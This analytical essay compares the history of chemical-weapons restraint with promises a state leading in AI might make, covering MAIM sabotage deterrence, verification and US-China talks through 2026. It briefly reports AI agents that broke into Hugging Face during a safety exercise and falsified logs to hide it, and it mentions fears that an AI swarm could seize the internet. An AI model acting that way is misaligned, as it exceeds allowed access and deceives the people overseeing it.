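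Korea is a better example. The United States had large stocks of gas left from 1945, and Chinese and North Korean troops were dug into hillsides much like the Japanese positions against which Marshall had wanted to use it. The US government discussed using atomic bombs at length, so it could hardly have considered gas too destructive. But the Soviet Union could have helped its allies to retaliate, and Eisenhower already worried about Soviet attacks on Japanese cities. During the war North Korea and China accused American forces of using poison gas, but nobody has substantiated the charge. Gas was a real option in Korea, but using it carried some risk of a response.

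The French wars are weaker evidence. At Dien Bien Phu the French garrison was surrounded, and gas drifting between the trenches would have threatened both sides. Elsewhere in Indochina, guerrillas offered few fixed targets. The historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented French special units in Algeria using irritant gas against fighters who sheltered in caves, so that war should not be counted among the cases without gas.

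In Afghanistan the Soviet army had an enormous chemical arsenal and fought guerrillas in caves and valleys, where gas could have been useful. The guerrillas could not have retaliated in kind. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet army of using chemical weapons there, but UN investigators could not settle the question, so the war might be either a striking case of restraint or an unproven breach.

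Whether Vietnam belongs among these cases depends on what counts as gas. American forces used thousands of tons of CS, a tear gas, partly to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, and sprayed herbicides over forests and crops. They also used napalm, which is an incendiary. Price's argument, which leaves out tear gas, is that herbicides fell outside the accepted category of chemical weapons and that the United States strengthened the tradition of non-use by not using lethal agents such as mustard or nerve gas.

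The table counts Japan's use of sneezing gas in China and Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine as breaches. American tear gas in Vietnam served a similar purpose, so a consistent standard has to treat it the same way. By that standard, the United States used a chemical weapon against an enemy with no comparable means to reply. It did not use lethal chemical weapons there, although Westmoreland had been ready to consider chemical agents in 1968.

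After these checks, Korea remains a plausible case of restraint, and so does Spain, though with serious doubt about retaliation. Vietnam counts as half a case, because the United States refrained from using lethal gas but broke the ban with irritants. The list therefore supports a more modest claim than the original one. States have several times refrained from using lethal gas against enemies with little or no gas of their own, but the decision seldom had only one likely explanation.

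Price and Tannenwald would object to this way of sorting, because they argue that a taboo influences the other explanations and so can't be separated from them. An army may be unready for gas warfare because officers and politicians have long regarded gas as illegitimate, and a general may see no use for a weapon because alternatives were developed to avoid the stigma. That is plausible, and it explains why armies never made gas part of their routine as they did aircraft. But the argument also makes the taboo hard to disprove, since almost any reason for holding back can count as its effect. By 1945 the American army was ready for gas warfare, and several of its generals thought gas would save lives. Leahy's objection and the opinion polls are better evidence for a taboo than unreadiness is.

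The same caution applies to their nuclear cases. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, State Department officials estimated how many civilians American tactical weapons would kill on the offshore islands, and Price and Tannenwald think this may have made Dulles less enthusiastic. They call it a moral concern that had nothing to do with retaliation. But the islands belonged to America's Nationalist ally, so the estimate shows concern for friendly civilians, not the enemy.

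### Did the ban protect "civilised" nations first?

Price and Tannenwald also explain why some victims received less protection than others. In their account, regulating warfare was one way for a state to show that it belonged to a society of civilised states, and the gas ban developed as a mark of that membership. The Hague Declaration of 1899 bound its parties only towards one another. The link between the ban and membership made it harder for industrial countries to treat gas as an ordinary weapon against each other, and easier to use it on peoples whom they placed outside that society. They cite the Italian claim that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, and Tariq Aziz's remark to his European questioners in 1988 about living on a civilised continent.

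Some American politicians talked the same way. During the Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would stop the United States from "using gas against the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". He thought gas was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. His remark is good evidence that some lawmakers imagined the victims of future gas attacks as people outside their own society, and that he was not ashamed to say so.

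The record of use fits the argument less well. The largest gas war in history took place between European states that had signed the Hague Declaration. Germany defended its chlorine attack of 1915 partly by arguing that the gas came from cylinders, not from the projectiles mentioned in the declaration. The ban therefore failed first among the civilised nations it is said to have protected first. Price and Tannenwald could reply that the division between European and colonial war hardened only after 1918, which would make it a feature of the interwar years more than of the ban itself.

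Most of the victims whom the attackers despised were also unable to retaliate in kind, so Ethiopia and China cannot show whether contempt or the inability to retaliate mattered more. The Second World War helps separate the two. Germany's leaders treated the Soviet people with extreme contempt, and Morrow dates Germany's violations against Soviet prisoners from the first day of the invasion in 1941. Yet Germany did not wage gas warfare against the Soviet army, whose government had gas. American hatred of the Japanese was intense, but the United States did not gas them even after Japan had lost the ability to retaliate. In these two wars, contempt alone was not enough to lead to gas warfare.

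Iraq's use of gas against Iran poses a different problem for Price and Tannenwald's argument. Neither country belonged to the society of European states they describe, and Iraq was not a colonial power looking down on an inferior. Their argument explains the reaction better than the attack, because Western governments tolerated gas in that war more readily than they would have in Europe. But those governments' wish to prevent an Iranian victory is a simpler explanation. The reaction to the gassing of Syrians in 2013 was far stronger, though Syrians were no closer to the old idea of a civilised nation than Iranians had been. Either more nations are now regarded as civilised, or governments protest more when the attacker is not their partner.

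The idea of civilisation probably mattered mainly on the side that used gas. It gave Italian leaders an excuse and made it easier for other governments to ignore the attacks. The victim's lack of gas and masks is a better predictor of who will suffer a gas attack.

### Nearly all the breaches involve gas

The breaches in the table all involve chemical weapons, except for Japan's germ attacks. Conclusions about bans in general therefore rest almost entirely on one class of weapon, which has an unusual history. Price and Tannenwald point out that the delegates of 1899 accepted a ban on gas shells partly because no army yet had any and the promise seemed to give up little. Later treaties could then be presented as confirming an existing rule. In the 1920s the chemical industry and the gas services exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which alarmed the public and strengthened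 the demand for a ban. A ban on a weapon that armies already rely on, or whose makers keep quiet about its dangers, would not have these advantages.

Gas is also easier to defend against than most modern weapons. Masks, suits and shelters greatly reduce its effect, so an attacker gains less by using it against a well-equipped victim. If no victim could protect itself against a weapon, the attacker's gain would not depend on the victim's equipment, and fear of retaliation might matter more.

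Some chemical attacks are easy to hide or deny. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and outsiders could usually identify the attacker. Leaders who broke a nuclear ban would therefore be more likely to be blamed, so the steady evasion of the gas ban does not imply that they would treat a nuclear ban the same way. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is encouraging but means researchers have no breach to compare with the restraint.

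Other rules show that fear of retaliation does not always preserve a ban. Price and Tannenwald ask why the prospect of gas in return should restrain governments when the prospect of submarine attacks or burning cities did not. In December 1941 the United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, although its own supply ships in the Pacific were vulnerable to the same attacks. The US Navy expected a large advantage, and Japan never used its submarines against Allied shipping on a comparable scale. The gas ban held in the same war. The reciprocity account can explain the difference by the greater gain from submarines, but it then needs a separate estimate of the gain from each weapon and cannot rely on fear of retaliation alone.

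A ban on one weapon can also make others seem acceptable. In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price concedes that the special stigma on gas has helped to normalise "conventional" weapons, though he still thinks the taboo worth defending. Restraint with one weapon did not spare the weaker side from heavy attack with others. The United States withheld gas from Japan, and nuclear weapons from North Korea and North Vietnam, but bombed all three heavily with other weapons. It gave up less by respecting a ban than would a state whose only decisive weapon was banned.

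## What the record implies if one state leads decisively in AI

In most of these cases, the attacker already had the weapon and the ban prohibited its use. A state far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly promise not to use AI-based weapons or hacking tools against weaker states. It could also promise not to build AI systems beyond an agreed level. Public debate often treats the two promises as one, but the historical record is much better evidence about the first.

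A weak state that relied on the leading state not to use its AI weapons would be in roughly Ethiopia's position in 1935. It could not retaliate in kind, so its safety would depend on the leading state's scruples, on other governments and on how little the leading state stood to gain from an attack.

Cases in which banned weapons were used apply only by analogy to a promise not to build an AI system. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required its members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. The victim of an attack can complain, but building a forbidden system may harm nobody at first, so other governments have to discover it themselves. A rival could retaliate in kind by starting to build too, but the leading state has little reason to fear this if the rival is years behind.

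### How far ahead the United States is

American companies have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index from many separate tests, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data it published with that finding run to December 2025.

Estimates from 2026 of the gap between the top American and Chinese models range from a near tie to nine months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". Fortune (2026) reported the scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks, two of which the developers could not have trained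 on. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes DeepSeek's own published estimate. Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The latest estimates come from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and the journalist Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

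| Date | Measure | Chinese models' lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Votes on Arena | 39 points, or 2.7 per cent | Fortune |
| April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 | 3 to 6 months | CFR |
| October 2026 | LiveBench | 3 per cent | The Business Times |
| Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | about 6½ months | 80,000 Hours |
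| November 2026 | Journalist's assessment | up to 9 months | Ahmed |

A model that scores slightly lower than another may still be several months behind it. The best models all score near the top of many tests, and people who vote on answers to everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters in harder work.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how it compared with American models depended on the test. It finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. British and American government testers then tried it on hacking tasks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models. The hacking result is more relevant to a promise not to attack weaker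 states, though no figure in the table measures military power.

Whether the lead will last is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's, which favours a lasting lead. But it also describes China matching the most powerful American model within about six months, with much less money and far fewer chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that part of China's capability is home-grown and part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If this is right, Washington cannot infer from today's gap what the gap would be after an American slowdown, because Chinese companies would have less to copy but more time to catch up.

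### When a lead would be decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A smaller lead in AI can still be decisive when rivals can neither match the leader's systems nor do comparable harm in return, even if the leader could never dominate them.

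A lead of a few months may not be enough, because the rival can retaliate later. The inequality used earlier assumed that a victim able to retaliate would do so from the next period on. Suppose instead that the rival needs k periods to catch up and then retaliates in every period after that. The leader's expected loss becomes

δᵏL/(1−δ)

With the same invented figures as before (g = 2, L = 1, δ = 0.8 and no other losses), the loss is 4 when k = 1, about 2.05 when k = 4 and about 1.64 when k = 5. The leader therefore attacks only if the rival is at least five periods behind.

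The loss disappears if the leader can use its advantage to stop the rival from ever catching up. Much of the disagreement about decisive leads is about whether it can. AI that builds better AI might make this possible without any hostile act, because the leader would pull further ahead each month. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process is starting to happen across the industry and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer. CFR also thinks the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up the next generation of models.

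Other writers doubt that a better model would bring military domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would outweigh factories, energy, logistics and alliances, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overcome them all. Bauschard is an education commentator who offers questions more than evidence. But the people who expect domination have not shown how it would happen either, and a lead of six or seven months is little evidence that it would.

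### Threatening to sabotage the leader

The best-known proposal for imposing consequences on a leading state is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which major powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

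Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks on other countries. They think the incentives and many of the means for such attacks already exist, so governments should make the resulting stand-off stable. They contrast this with calls for one state to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

In the inequality, sabotage raises p, the chance of retaliation, and L, the harm it does, even if the rival's AI is not as good as the leader's. Churchill threatened to retaliate if Germany used gas, whereas a state practising MAIM would sabotage the project before anyone could use the result, so the proposal concerns a promise not to build the AI.

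*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects could itself lead to war. It also predicts that better monitoring will make covert sabotage harder. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. It grants that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down and prevent a race.

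*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. A decisive lead would undermine both conditions, since the leader could use its AI to hide and defend its work. MAIM would then be weakest against the state that most needs restraining, so it would have to work while the lead was still small.

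The precedents given there are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War. In Iran and North Korea, much stronger states interfered with weaker ones, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. None of these cases shows a weaker state stopping a stronger one in peacetime, which is what deterring an AI leader would require. MAIM also offers little to a state with no serious means of sabotage. Such a state might benefit if China and the United States restrained each other, but it would have no say in whether they did.

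### Inspectors and coalitions

A second approach is to let outsiders check what companies and governments build. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement on AI research done by AI. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for internationally coordinated limits on the speed of such research.

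Amodei proposes that independent experts, whom he calls embedded evaluators, have the same access as a company's employees and check whether it keeps its commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and says that Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Such evaluators would be much better placed to detect a breach than the inspectors who spent a decade unable to find Syria's hidden weapons, but they can only report a breach, and somebody else has to punish it.

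The most powerful state is hard to punish for breaking a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows serious breaches to be referred to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Syria gave up most of its sarin under the threat of American bombing, but a state with a decisive lead in AI would by definition face no comparable threat. Before any state gains such a lead, inspections could still warn its rivals in time for them to respond. They would also give a reluctant leader some assurance that its rivals were not cheating.

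Weaker states might also act together. The record of weapons bans suggests that such states can help to stigmatise a weapon, as non-nuclear states did through the United Nations, but seldom force a strong state to give it up.

Some third parties have more leverage in AI because the leader needs what they make. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. Judging from how the industry works, a coalition that stopped supplying a state that broke its promise would do it much more harm than the 1935 sanctions did to Italy. No such coalition exists, and its most likely members rely on the United States for their defence, so they would find it far easier to cut off China.

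### The case for keeping the lead

Many Americans in AI and government believe a large lead brings safety if the right state holds it. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI", because the countries that lead can shape the rules for everyone else. It says democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power and should not squander it.

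Amodei also makes a safety argument. He wants the leading countries to slow down so that companies have time to learn how to control their systems. If they slow down by more than their lead, he writes, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them without taking the same care. He therefore wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he calls a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interest, which is a reason to examine it but does not make it wrong.

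The historical cases give some support to the argument that democracies show more restraint. The clearest examples of restraint towards an enemy without the weapon are American, and Italy, Japan and Iraq used gas under governments that did not answer to voters. But the United States also dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in 1945. AI-based weapons do not yet carry a stigma like the one nuclear weapons later acquired, so Hiroshima may be a closer guide than the 1991 Gulf War to how a democratic leader would treat them.

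Critics also doubt that any lead would be large enough for its holder to relax. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American fear of China depends less on test results than on impressive facts about China that matter little for the best models. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to use that power for AI. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

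Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also leads them to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, and their leaders had endorsed a principle about military use, but the governments had not agreed to limit what either side builds.

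The first relevant promise came in 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little cooperation followed until May 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

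A second summit, in Washington in late September, added a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry announced a round of talks for November, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. This comes closest to addressing what each side builds, but comparing test methods would not commit either side to stop building anything.

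Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the two sides promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough.

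If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders promised to limit how their states use AI in war, but a state could keep a human in charge and still attack a defenceless neighbour with AI. The promise also has no inspectors or penalties behind it.

Other developments that month went against cooperation. Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same gathering in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had said in September that it wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A body in which every state has a voice might suit weaker states, but the leading state opposes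 it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Chris McGuire, a former American security official, who thinks the September summit may have come close to the most that relations currently allow. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It may make American companies more careful, but it gives other states no way to hold the United States to anything.

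### Where the comparison with gas breaks down

A nuclear-armed rival can retaliate without AI. China and Russia could threaten an AI leader with something worse than retaliation in kind, as the coalition threatened Saddam Hussein in 1991. Even a very large American lead would therefore not leave them in Ethiopia's position unless AI could disable their nuclear forces, which nobody has shown it can do. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally would be far more exposed, and the gas cases are closest to their situation.

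Breaches could be harder to detect than gas attacks. A cyberattack leaves no blistered patients for a foreign doctor to examine, and it may be unintentional. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that act on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel between two governments would work only if both first required their companies to report serious incidents.

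Morrow credited the good record of the gas ban largely to commanders' control over the weapon. AI agents that attack targets nobody assigned to them are more like soldiers who loot without orders, so a ban on AI attacks may be harder to keep than the ban on gas, even between governments that both want to keep it.

A promise about AI also lacks an obvious line. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas a rule allowing some gas would leave the two sides arguing over how much, where and when. Even the "no gas" rule was unclear about tear gas. The rule that a human must decide on any nuclear launch is nearly as clear as "no gas". Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement is less clear, because each side can decide for itself which military actions are major. Limits on building AI are vaguer still. Amodei wants "speed limits"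 on AI that improves itself, and any such limit would be a number that the parties would have to negotiate, measure and revise as the technology changed.

A promise not to build may be easier to keep than a ban on gas, because the builder bears some of the danger itself. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. A government that believed this would have a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals could do to it. In the inequality, the danger adds to c, which does not depend on the victim's strength.

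The danger of an AI system restrains the leading state only as far as that state believes in it, and the state may not count the harm to other countries, which would suffer much of it. A government that thinks its rival will build the system anyway may also conclude that holding back would not make it safer. Iraq kept using gas after some of it blew back over Iraqi lines at Fao.
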